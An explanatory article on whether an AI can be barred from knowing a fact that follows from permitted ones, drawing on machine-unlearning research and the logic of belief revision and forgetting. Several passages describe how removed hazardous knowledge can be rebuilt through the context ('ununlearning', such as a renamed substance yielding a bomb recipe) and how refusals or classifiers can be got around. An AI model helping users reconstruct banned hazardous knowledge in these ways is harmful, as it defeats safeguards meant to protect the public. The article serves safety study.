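# Banning specific facts from an AI when they can be deduced from permitted ones

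## What does it mean to ban a fact from an AI?

Banning a fact from an AI means building or altering the system so that it does not know that fact but stays competent at everything else. Developers have tried this mostly with hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, and with private data about people. But a system that reasons well may still be able to deduce the banned fact from others it knows.

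The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, put the problem in terms of arithmetic. He asked how anyone could build an excellent mathematician who has no idea, and no wish to learn, whether 333 is prime. A prime is a whole number above 1 that nothing divides evenly except 1 and the number itself. 333 is not one, and a quick way to see it is the schoolroom trick of casting out nines: add up the digits, and if the sum is a multiple of 9, so is the number. Here 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The trick works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9, so that

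333 = 3 × (99 + 1) + 3 × (9 + 1) + 3 = 9 × 33 + 9 × 3 + 9 = 9 × 37.

Suppose the builder deletes casting out nines, and someone then asks the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Multiplying out the bracket gives 300 + 30 + 3, or 333, which shows that 333 is the product of 3 and 111. The question didn't mention primes or 333.

To stop an AI mathematician from deducing that 333 is not prime, its builder would have to remove casting out nines and the rule for multiplying out a bracket. The builder would also have to remove short division, since dividing 333 by 3 leaves no remainder, and counting in threes, since 333 is the next multiple of 3 after 330. The builder could delete the concept of a prime, but then the mathematician could not tell anyone that 331 is prime either. None of these skills is specific to 333. Each has many other uses, and a mathematician without them is not a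 good one. The remaining option is to keep every skill and block only the last step, at 333 itself, which is harder than it sounds.

### Premises and what follows from them

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "333 is not prime". An inference is a step from some propositions, called premises, to another. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. These two facts, with the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child, imply a third, that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Wu and colleagues treat the rule as strict, though in real families it is only a good guess because some children are stepchildren. If only the third fact is deleted, anyone who knows the other two and the rule can deduce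 it again in one step.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set together with everything that follows from it. You can build it by applying every rule to the facts, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Wu and colleagues define it as the smallest set that contains the original facts and to which the rules add nothing. The closure of Camila's marriage and Wyatt's parentage includes the third fact, even if nobody ever wrote it down. The closure of ordinary arithmetic is infinite and includes "333 is not prime".

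Banning a fact from an AI can mean two things. In the weak sense, the fact is not on the list of things the system holds. In the strong sense, it also can't be deduced from that list, so at least one of the premises that imply it must be removed too.

The premises that imply a banned fact also support permitted ones. *UnUnlearning*, a 2024 position paper from Google DeepMind by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, gives an example with six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Whatever has an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer bans tigers and deletes the concept perfectly, every feature that defines a tiger remains, because the definitions of cat and zebra need them, and a user can reconstruct the concept with a one-line description. If the developer deletes "striped"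 as well, the model also loses the concept of a zebra. Real knowledge is much more densely connected. Some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a possibility that Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes as an open problem.

### Where a language model can have a fact

A language model can store a fact in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but the fact has no separate entry there. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that, unlike with a database, nobody can look up one piece of information among the weights and cleanly delete it.

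The fact can also be in the context, which is the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question, attached documents and search results. Changing the weights does not remove a fact from the context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without text about certain hazardous biology and found that the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the context.

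A model can also derive the fact while it reasons, when neither the weights nor the context contains it. A model might remember that 333 is composite, read it in a user's message, or work it out by adding up the digits. The premises can come from both the weights and the context. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a developer who strips every mention of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model works out the recipe from the chemistry it knows. The description supplies one premise and the weights supply the others, so it is hard to say who supplied the recipe. They call bringing removed knowledge back through the context "ununlearning".

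### Knowing a fact and saying it

Most safeguards on commercial models are designed to keep a model from stating a fact without removing its knowledge of that fact. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic explicitly says that these layers guard against dangerous outputs without changing the knowledge in the underlying model. A determined attacker may find wording that gets past them.

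*Token Inoculation*, a method introduced in *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026), clearly illustrates the distinction. It trains a model to answer hazardous questions when a special marker opens its reply and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model can write the marker, but the user cannot. The model keeps all of the hazardous knowledge, so someone who gets around the marker can obtain it, a risk the paper acknowledges.

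Banning an AI from saying a fact would be enough for a pathogen recipe, if the ban held, because the harm starts when a person gets the recipe. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that with dual-use information, which can serve both good and bad ends, developers really care about what the end user can obtain. The paper still judges it safer to keep the material out of training, because safeguards added afterwards are not yet robust. The case for banning an AI from knowing a fact is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, train the refusals away, and run the model without the developer's classifiers.

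### Why developers want such bans

Concern about hazardous knowledge motivates most of the recent work. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering harmful content out of the training data, with hazardous biosecurity knowledge as the main concern. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese laboratory cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights.

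Private data raises a different, partly legal problem. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed. Some developers remove personal data before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of that model's pre-training text. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, since the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. That seems right for a telephone number, but less clearly so for a fact like the name of Camila Flores's child, which can be deduced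 from two other records.

The third motive is older and more speculative. Some theorists would like an AI that does not model human minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a system that understands material objects and technology very well but minds only in some crude, approved way. One reason is that a good psychological model of a person makes it easier to manipulate them. Another is what the entry calls mindcrime, the worry that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be someone who can suffer. *Thoughts on Human Models* adds that such a system's work may be easier to check. If an AI designs a city's transit network without any model of people, human reviewers' approval is decent evidence that the design is good, but that evidence is weaker if the AI can predict what reviewers like. Banning an AI only from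 saying what it knows is useless for these purposes, because the harm lies in having the model of a person or acting on it.

The entanglement is also worst here. A transit network is for people, so the task of designing one is hard even to specify without referring to them, and *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety.

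Some motives for banning facts are harmful, such as censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that simple keyword matching or blocking web domains can remove specific facts or historical events from a model's training data.

### Three ways to impose a ban

In data filtering, the developer removes text on the forbidden subject before training the model on what is left. O'Brien and colleagues built a pipeline that first checks documents against a list of key terms. About 92 percent of the pre-training documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. The pipeline is designed to send the rest to a classifier, which judges whether a document that mentions pathogens, for example, is hazardous or ordinary biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar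 method used at Anthropic, in which a classifier scored each document for harmfulness and those above a threshold were dropped. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would get 25. That drop is a third of the model's margin over chance, which is far from deleting a fact. A developer who wants to ban a proposition can use a filter only to remove documents.

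Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, ideally with no loss elsewhere. One common method, gradient ascent, roughly reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Bogen and colleagues warn that the word "unlearning" covers two different aims: removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing particular outputs. The usual standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch without the data, but even retraining doesn't guarantee suppression, because models generalize. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him.

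The most important distinction for deduction is the one Wu and colleagues draw between superficial and deep unlearning. Unlearning is superficial if the model no longer recalls the target fact but keeps premises from which it can be deduced. It is deep if the fact cannot be deduced from what the model retains. In their notation, deep unlearning of a fact *k* requires that *k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*), where *K* is the set of facts the model held, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, *R* the rules, and Ω the deductive closure, meaning the retained facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), well-known benchmarks test whether the model can still produce the target and whether it remains useful, but do not test whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

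The remaining approach is to make the AI prefer not to find out, which so far is more an idea than a technique. Yudkowsky calls the result an epistemic exclusion. This is a hypothetical limitation under which an AI does not model some particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way that makes its predictions less accurate. For the limitation to be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would keep it when free to redesign itself, the AI must also not want to model that part. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had investigated how to do this. His other example was an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. He suspected that simple attempts would leave the AI with something that functioned as a model of the basement under another description.

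Some things look easier to exclude than others. The Arbital entry suggests that an AI could do without any model of distant alien civilizations without losing much, since no aliens are visible and nothing else in its picture of the world depends on them. The number 333 is at the other extreme because it is connected to all of arithmetic.

Yudkowsky also conceded that the examples of the mathematician and the basement set a higher standard than people are likely to need in practice. A partial exclusion may be enough for their purpose, even if the model predicts other things imperfectly and still knows something about the forbidden subject. A laboratory worried about pathogens could accept a model that is somewhat worse at virology and retains some hazardous knowledge, provided that knowledge is too limited to help anyone build a weapon.

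## Why must a premise go if the forbidden fact is to stay out?

A reasoner that draws every conclusion its beliefs support cannot hold the premises of a fact without also holding the fact. To prove this, write Cn(*A*) for the deductive closure of a set of statements *A*, and call a set of beliefs *K* closed if *K* = Cn(*K*). Suppose that *K* is closed and contains the statements *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, which together entail *p*. Then *p* is in Cn(*K*), and therefore in *K*.

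1. Because *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ entail *p*, *p* belongs to Cn({*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ}).
2. In deductive logic, adding premises never takes a consequence away. Whatever follows from part of *K* therefore follows from the whole of *K*, and *p* belongs to Cn(*K*).
3. Since *K* is closed, Cn(*K*) is just *K*. So *p* belongs to *K*.

A closed set without *p* must therefore lack at least one of *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, and at least one member of any other group of statements that entails *p*. Only minimal premise sets matter here. A minimal premise set for *p* is a set of statements that entails *p* but would stop entailing it if any member were removed. A closed set without *p* omits at least one member of every such set.

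Omitting one premise from each minimal set that proves *p* is also enough to keep *p* from being proved. Any proof of *p* uses only finitely many premises, and removing any that aren't needed leaves a minimal set that still proves *p*. So if every minimal set is missing a premise, the remaining premises can't prove *p*.

No ban can remove a truth of pure logic, such as "333 is prime or it is not", because it follows from no premises at all and there is nothing to take away. The fact that 333 is 9 × 37 is not quite in that position, but it is close. It follows from four rules that define addition and multiplication, where *n* + 1 means the next number after *n*:

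*m* + 0 = *m*  
*m* + (*n* + 1) = (*m* + *n*) + 1  
*m* × 0 = 0  
*m* × (*n* + 1) = (*m* × *n*) + *m*

If a set of beliefs includes everything that can be deduced from it but lacks 333 = 9 × 37, it must also lack at least one of these premises. Casting out nines and short division are only shortcuts to results that already follow from the four rules, so a builder who deletes those shortcuts still hasn't removed a premise.

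### Two derivations and four cuts

Many facts have more than one derivation. Take Camila Flores again, let *p* be the forbidden fact that Wyatt Ross is her child, and suppose that a system holds four statements:

- *q*: Camila's husband is Wyatt's father.
- *q* → *p*: If Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child.
- *r*: Wyatt's birth certificate names Camila as his mother.
- *r* → *p*: If the certificate names Camila as his mother, then Wyatt is Camila's child.

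The minimal premise sets that yield *p* are {*q*, *q* → *p*} and {*r*, *r* → *p*}. Deleting *q* alone does not block *p*, because the birth certificate still yields it. A cut is a set of premises whose removal breaks every derivation of *p*. The four smallest cuts here each contain two premises, one from each set.

| Cut | Statements left | A case where these are true and *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
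| *q*, *r* | *q* → *p*, *r* → *p* | *q* false, *r* false |
| *q*, *r* → *p* | *q* → *p*, *r* | *q* false, *r* true |
| *q* → *p*, *r* | *q*, *r* → *p* | *q* true, *r* false |
| *q* → *p*, *r* → *p* | *q*, *r* | *q* true, *r* true |

The last column shows that each cut works, since a conclusion that follows from some statements cannot be false while they are all true.

The number of possible cuts grows quickly with the number of derivations. A fact with ten separate derivations of two premises each has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest cuts, each of which removes ten statements. If all the derivations instead share a premise, deleting that premise is enough. Wu and colleagues compute cuts of this kind for facts in language models.

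The four cuts in the table are logically equally good. In *Belief Revision*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors illustrates this with a database about a bird caught in a trap. The database holds that all European swans are white, that the bird is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one of the four statements has to go, but logic doesn't determine which. He finds the same problem when someone wants to remove a conclusion without new evidence against it.

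Choosing which premise to delete therefore requires a ranking that logic doesn't supply. Gärdenfors mentions two ideas, losing as little information as possible and giving up the beliefs that matter least. He calls a belief's place in such a ranking its epistemic entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, laws of nature should generally rank above single facts because they explain more. On that ranking, a developer would delete *q* and *r*, two records about one family, and keep the general rules about parents and certificates. A developer worried about pathogens would try to delete particular strains and procedures and keep general biology. This approach is sensible when the premises include particular facts, but it doesn't help with 333, where every premise is a general rule.

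### What else a closed set loses

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out the standard formal treatment of removing a belief. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a legislature may repeal one provision and find that others still imply it. The three called the removal of *p* from a closed set *K* a contraction, now usually written *K* ÷ *p*. The result must itself be closed, must contain nothing that was not in *K*, and must not contain *p* unless *p* is a logical truth. An agent that contracts by *p* ends up with no opinion about *p*, rather than believing it false, and this is what a ban on knowing *p* requires.

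A contraction should also remove as little as possible, so an obvious approach is to keep one of the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*. Even then, a closed set can never lose *p* alone. Take any statement *s*, say that it rained in Lund on 1 May 1985. If *K* contains *p*, it also contains "*p* or *s*" and "*p* or not *s*", because each follows from *p*. But these two together imply *p*, because "*p* or *s*" gives *p* if *s* is false, and "*p* or not *s*" gives *p* if *s* is true. So at least one of the pair must go too, and the same is true for every sentence *s* in the language.

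A largest subset that does not imply *p* loses exactly one of each pair "*p* or *s*" and "*p* or not *s*". Suppose it lacked both. Because the subset is as large as possible, adding "*p* or *s*" would make it imply *p*, so it must already contain "if *s*, then *p*". Likewise, adding "*p* or not *s*" would make it imply *p*, so it must already contain "if not *s*, then *p*". Together those two statements imply *p*, which contradicts the assumption that the subset does not.

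This has a bizarre consequence if the agent later learns that *p* is false. The agent will conclude that it rained in Lund if it kept "*p* or *s*", and that it did not rain there if it kept "*p* or not *s*". Either way, the agent ends up with a firm opinion on whether it rained in Lund, and on every other question its language can express.

The opposite policy keeps only what all the largest subsets have in common, which discards far too much. Let *t* be the unrelated belief that snow is white. Some largest subset contains "*p* or not *t*", and it cannot also contain *t*, because the two together imply *p*. So an agent that forgets one fact about a pathogen also forgets that snow is white. Alchourrón and colleagues' solution, partial meet contraction, lies between these policies. It uses a ranking to select the best of the largest subsets and keeps whatever the selected ones share.

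### Whether the lost beliefs should come back

Partial meet contraction has a further property, recovery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most debated in the field. In symbols,

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*,

where "+ *p*" means adding *p* and drawing all the consequences. If an agent removes *p* and then puts it back, it regains everything it lost. That seems right for someone who decides that there is no dollar in her pocket after all and then finds the dollar. It amounts to saying that for every belief *x* the agent gave up, it kept the conditional "if *p*, then *x*".

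The Encyclopedia gives two counterexamples to recovery. In one, a reader reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

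The other counterexample could be a privacy case. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to stop believing that George is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal after all. Under recovery, restoring the belief that he is a criminal also restores the belief that he is a mass murderer. If a developer had removed the claim that George is a criminal from an AI at his request, a user who mentioned the shoplifting would restore the accusation of murder. Recovery may suit a person who corrects a mistake, but it is a bad property for a ban because one sentence from a user can undo the whole removal.

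Recovery is surprisingly hard to get rid of in closed sets. One attempt replaces it with a milder rule, core-retainment, which allows giving up a belief only if it contributes in some way to implying *p*. But the conditional "if *p*, then *x*" never contributes to implying *p*. In classical logic the conditional is automatically true when *p* is false, so adding it to other beliefs can't help them rule out that *p* is false. The milder rule therefore protects every such conditional, and recovery still holds.

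Another attempt, Rott and Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them forces her to give up the other too. The Encyclopedia lists finding a plausible contraction of closed sets that avoids recovery as an open problem.

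### Removing premises from a finite base

Much of the trouble comes from treating every consequence of a belief as an independent belief. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* believes "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" only because it follows. Many logicians therefore work with a belief base, a set of statements that the agent holds independently and that need not include everything that follows from them. The agent's other beliefs are derived from the base, and the agent loses them when the base no longer implies them.

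Recovery no longer holds in general. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". The second statement implies the first, so removing the belief that the coin was tossed means deleting both. If the agent then learns that the coin was tossed after all, it regains that belief but not the belief that the coin landed heads.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Kernel contraction* develops a method that suits bases well. His kernels are the minimal premise sets of the closure proof. An incision function selects at least one statement from each kernel, and the contraction deletes only those statements. An incision function could make any of the four cuts in the Camila example. Hansson showed that every partial meet contraction is a kernel contraction, but not the reverse.

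The difference is that an incision function may delete more premises than it needs to. If two derivations share the premise that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, deleting it breaks both, but an incision function may also delete the other premise of one derivation. Partial meet contraction cannot give that result. Hansson also found kernel contraction better suited to repeated changes, which would matter to a company that handles one deletion request after another.

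Deleting every statement that asserts *p* is not enough to keep *p* out, even in a small base. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a base with four members: "*p*", "*p* and *q*", "*p* or *q*", and "*p* if and only if *q*". After "*p*" and "*p* and *q*" are deleted, the other two still imply *p*. "*p* or *q*" means that at least one is true, and "*p* if and only if *q*" means that both are true or both are false, so both must be true. One of these two statements must go too, although neither asserts *p*.

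Two agents can also agree on everything and still respond differently to the same new information. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers Smith's vote from his belief about the party and his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. At this point, they would answer any question about the party or Smith's vote the same way. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

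An AI system's answers before a deletion therefore do not determine what else it will lose. Kernel contraction also requires a list of separate statements to delete from. A set of training documents comes fairly close to such a list, but a language model's weights do not. The closure proof applies even without a list, because each kernel must lose a member if *p* is to stay out of everything that follows from a base, however the system stores that base.

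### Premises that are only probable

A reasoner need not be certain of anything for a similar result to hold. Let P(*p*) be its credence in *p*, meaning its degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that its credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Then

P(*p*) ≥ P(*q*) + P(*q* → *p*) − 1.

*q* → *p* is false only when *q* is true and *p* is false, so P(*q* → *p*) = 1 − P(*q* and not *p*). Therefore P(*q*) + P(*q* → *p*) − 1 equals P(*q*) − P(*q* and not *p*), which is P(*q* and *p*). Since *p* is at least as probable as "*q* and *p*", P(*p*) is at least P(*q*) + P(*q* → *p*) − 1.

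If the reasoner gives both premises a credence of 0.95, its credence in *p* must be at least 0.90. A developer who wants that credence to be no higher than 0.5 has to lower the credences in the premises until they add up to no more than 1.5, for example to 0.75 each. If *p* can also be derived through *r*, the credences in that derivation's premises have to be lowered too. A developer can therefore make the reasoner less certain of the premises instead of deleting them, but this also weakens the support for every permitted conclusion that relies on them.

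The bound weakens as derivations get longer, because the doubts add up. With *n* premises,

P(*p*) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ),

where each *d* is 1 minus the credence in that premise. Twenty premises at 0.95 each have total doubts of 1, so the bound falls to zero, and coherence alone no longer forces any confidence in the conclusion. That is the least the reasoner could believe, not a prediction. If the twenty premises are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and *p* must be at least that probable. A ban has more room when the fact depends on a long chain of shaky premises than when it is one step away from two solid ones.

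### Dropping a premise or changing the reasoning

A developer who wants to keep *p* out of a system that holds *q* and *q* → *p* has three options:

- drop one of the premises;
- disable the system's ability to make inferences;
- block the inference from these premises to *p* and allow it everywhere else.

The proof shows that if the system's beliefs are to remain closed, meaning that it believes everything its beliefs entail, the developer must remove a premise to keep *p* out. The other options give up closure. Disabling inference would leave a system that could not do arithmetic or much else. Blocking a single inference sacrifices much less, and the proof does not rule it out. But if the system also held *r* and *r* → *p*, the developer would have to block that inference too.

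Writing an exception into a rule drops the original premise for a weaker one, though it can look like blocking an inference. Gärdenfors notes that after the black swan turns up, the owner of the database could give up "all European swans are white" and keep "all European swans except the one caught in the trap are white". The system still draws every conclusion its beliefs support. A developer could do the same, provided that the exception covers every derivation. That is easy for one trapped bird, but for 333 the exceptions would have to cover 9 × 37, 3 × 111, 300 + 33, and any other calculation that gives 333.

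Many everyday rules allow exceptions, so a developer can sometimes block a conclusion by adding a premise instead of deleting one. The proof's second step assumed that new premises never remove a conclusion, which is false of rules such as "a husband's child is also his wife's, unless there is reason to think otherwise". *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) gives an example from answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that uses such rules. A program containing only "*a*, unless *b*" yields *a*, but adding *b* removes that conclusion. Similarly, a developer could add the statement that Wyatt is a child from his father's earlier marriage. But the statement might be false, and the birth certificate would still point to Camila. If the rule has no exceptions, adding a premise doesn't work, because the old premises still imply *p* whatever else is added.

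### Banning a whole vocabulary

It may be a mistake to ban a single sentence. A developer could instead ban a word, along with every statement that contains it. Logicians call this operation forgetting, and Delgrande recounts a method for it that the logician George Boole gave in 1854. To forget *q*, one writes out the theory once with *q* replaced by "true" and once with *q* replaced by "false", then joins the two versions with "or". For example, the theory "if *p*, then *q*, and if *q*, then *r*" reduces to *r* when *q* is replaced by "true", and to "not *p*" when *q* is replaced by "false". Joining these gives "*r* or not *p*", which is equivalent to "if *p*, then *r*", so the connection *q* made between *p* and *r* remains after *q* is removed.

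Lin and Reiter extended the idea in 1994 to relations such as being a student. Their version allows any situation that matches one the original theory allowed, except perhaps in who counts as a student. Delgrande's own definition is simpler and works for almost any logic. Forgetting a set of terms ρ from a theory Γ gives

F(Γ, ρ) = Cn(Γ) ∩ *L*(σ \ ρ),

where σ is the whole vocabulary and *L*(σ \ ρ) is the set of sentences that use none of the forgotten terms. In words, draw every conclusion first, and then throw away the sentences that mention a banned term. The developer never has to choose among cuts, because once the banned terms are fixed there is only one possible result.

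But forgetting a word also preserves every consequence that the remaining vocabulary can express, which defeats the ban whenever permitted words can define the banned one. Shumailov and colleagues define a tiger as a big, striped cat. If a theory contains this definition and the fact that an animal called Rajah is a big, striped cat, it implies that Rajah is a tiger. Forgetting "tiger" removes the sentence "Rajah is a tiger" but keeps "Rajah is a big, striped cat". Anyone who supplies a new word for big, striped cats can then draw the old conclusion under the new name.

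Suppose that Γ implies that a banned term *T* applies to exactly the things that satisfy some description *D*, and that *D* uses only permitted words. If we replace *T* with *D* throughout any consequence of Γ that mentions *T*, the new sentence is also a consequence of Γ. It contains no banned word, so forgetting keeps it. Adding the definition "*T* means *D*" then recovers the original sentence, so forgetting has removed the word without removing any information. Lin and Reiter's version does no better, since its result implies at least everything that Delgrande's version keeps.

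Leaving the definition unwritten doesn't help either. The logician Evert Beth proved this for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If a theory and the facts stated in the permitted vocabulary together always settle what the banned term applies to, then the term has an explicit definition in permitted words.

Forgetting a term removes information when the other terms don't determine it. If a theory contains only the facts that John is a student and that Joan is a teacher, forgetting "student" leaves only the fact about Joan. But it would also remove everything else known about students. Delgrande illustrates this with the belief that hummingbirds reach British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. If the climate changes and they now arrive when the blackcurrant flowers, forgetting "hummingbird" removes the outdated belief, but also what is known about the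 birds' size and colouring. Delgrande concludes that contraction is the right operation for removing a single fact. Trying to forget only the sentence "John is a student", by discarding the sentences in which it appears, also fails, because "someone who is identical to John is a student" remains and implies it.

If the banned term can be defined, the developer also has to ban words in its definition. For "prime", those would include both "divided by" and "times", since either is enough to define a prime. Even that would not hide the fact about 333, because nine 37s can be added up to 333 using only "plus".

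## Does the argument assume a perfect reasoner?

The closure proof applies to sets of beliefs that contain everything they imply, but no real agent has such a set. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic does not know the answer to every sum. The standard logic of knowledge makes the same assumption, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it means and how much of it to keep. The case against bans depends on only a small part of that assumption.

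### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard model of knowledge in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates it with Zoe, who can't see her yard but has good hearing. There may be a hen in the yard, which would always be clucking, and there may be a dog, which never barks. That makes four possible worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. She knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one. She doesn't know whether there is a dog because only one of those worlds contains a dog.

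In general, an agent knows φ in a world *w* if and only if φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information in *w*. Logicians write "the agent knows φ" as *K*φ.

Now suppose Zoe learns that if there is a hen in the yard, there is no dog. This rules out the world with both animals and leaves only the world with a hen and no dog. By the definition, Zoe knows there is no dog. In the model, she never knows both premises without also knowing the conclusion.

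The result is stranger in mathematics. If the rules of addition and multiplication hold in every world, then 333 is 9 × 37 in every world, and Zoe knows this whatever she has heard. The model therefore rules out Yudkowsky's mathematician who has no idea whether 333 is prime, but it also rules out children who are bad at arithmetic.

### How omniscience follows

Two principles hold in every model of this kind. The first, axiom K, concerns implications that the agent knows:

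*K*(φ → ψ) → (*K*φ → *K*ψ).

If φ → ψ and φ are both true in every world the agent considers possible, then ψ is true in all of those worlds too. The rule of generalization lets us infer *K*φ whenever φ is valid (true in every world of every model), since φ is then true in every world the agent considers possible.

Suppose that an agent knows *q*₁ and *q*₂, which together entail *p*.

1. Because *q*₁ and *q*₂ entail *p*, the sentence *q*₁ → (*q*₂ → *p*) is valid.
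2. By generalization, the agent knows it: *K*(*q*₁ → (*q*₂ → *p*)).
3. By axiom K, if the agent knows *q*₁, it knows *q*₂ → *p*. It does know *q*₁, so *K*(*q*₂ → *p*).
4. By axiom K again, if the agent knows *q*₂, it knows *p*. It does know *q*₂, so *K**p*.

Each further premise takes one more use of axiom K. With no premises, generalization alone gives the agent every logical truth. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience. It doesn't depend on which worlds the agent can tell apart, so anyone who models knowledge this way has to accept it.

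"Logical omniscience" covers several different conditions. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven.

| Condition | What the agent must know |
|---|---|
| Valid sentences | Every valid sentence |
| Logical entailment | ψ, if it knows φ and φ entails ψ |
| Logical equivalence | ψ, if it knows φ and the two are logically equivalent |
| Valid implication | ψ, if it knows φ and "φ → ψ" is valid |
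| Known implication | ψ, if it knows both φ and "φ → ψ" |
| Conjunction | φ, and also ψ, if it knows "φ and ψ" |
| Disjunction | "φ or ψ", for any ψ, if it knows φ |

The case against bans doesn't need most of these assumptions. A system that holds "Camila's husband is Wyatt's father" and "if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child" needs only closure under known implication to reach the forbidden fact. It doesn't need to know every logical truth, or to believe "Wyatt is Camila's child or it rained in Lund". When the premises are general rules, as with 333, the reasoner must also apply them to particular numbers, which is a very simple kind of valid implication.

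The reasoner doesn't have to meet even these conditions in all its reasoning. The developer has to break every derivation of the forbidden fact, so a reasoner that misses almost everything its beliefs imply can still defeat a ban if it is good at the few steps needed to complete one derivation.

Jago's claim that closure under entailment implies the other six conditions assumes that an agent can combine separate pieces of knowledge. Entailment, as he defines it, starts from one known sentence, while known implication starts from two, φ and "φ → ψ". To get from closure under entailment to closure under known implication, the agent must be able to put those two sentences together into a single piece of knowledge. This happens automatically in possible-worlds models, but real agents sometimes fail to do it.

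### What the idealisation describes

Hintikka saw this problem in the same book, where he called it "clearly inadmissible" to conclude that someone knows *q* merely because it follows from something else they know, since they may not see the connection. He kept the logic but reinterpreted it. Suppose someone says they know the axioms of a theory but not whether a certain theorem is true. If an argument they would accept leads from the axioms to the theorem, it would be irrational for them to hear it and still say they don't know. Hintikka called their position indefensible. On this reading, the logic describes what a person could be brought to accept from what they already know.

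Critics disliked the word "indefensible". The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out that "she knows the axioms but not the theorem" may be a true description of somebody, and there is nothing indefensible about a true description. Jago has a more serious objection, that Hintikka's test and his logic give different results. Almost anyone would accept that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but the logic doesn't count this as known because it is not a truth of logic. There are also proofs in the logic that people would not accept, because some involve sentences too long for anyone to read and some use steps that certain logicians reject. Hintikka could avoid these cases by replacing "an argument the person would accept" with "a proof", but his defence would then amount to the claim that a person's knowledge commits them to whatever can be proved from it, which is what it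 was supposed to justify.

That is circular as a defence of a theory of knowledge, but the circularity hardly matters for a ban, because a developer wants to know whether a proof exists and whether anyone can get the system to accept it. Hintikka's original wording fits an AI system with a persistent user rather well. The system may never have combined the premises, but the user can lead it through the argument one step at a time.

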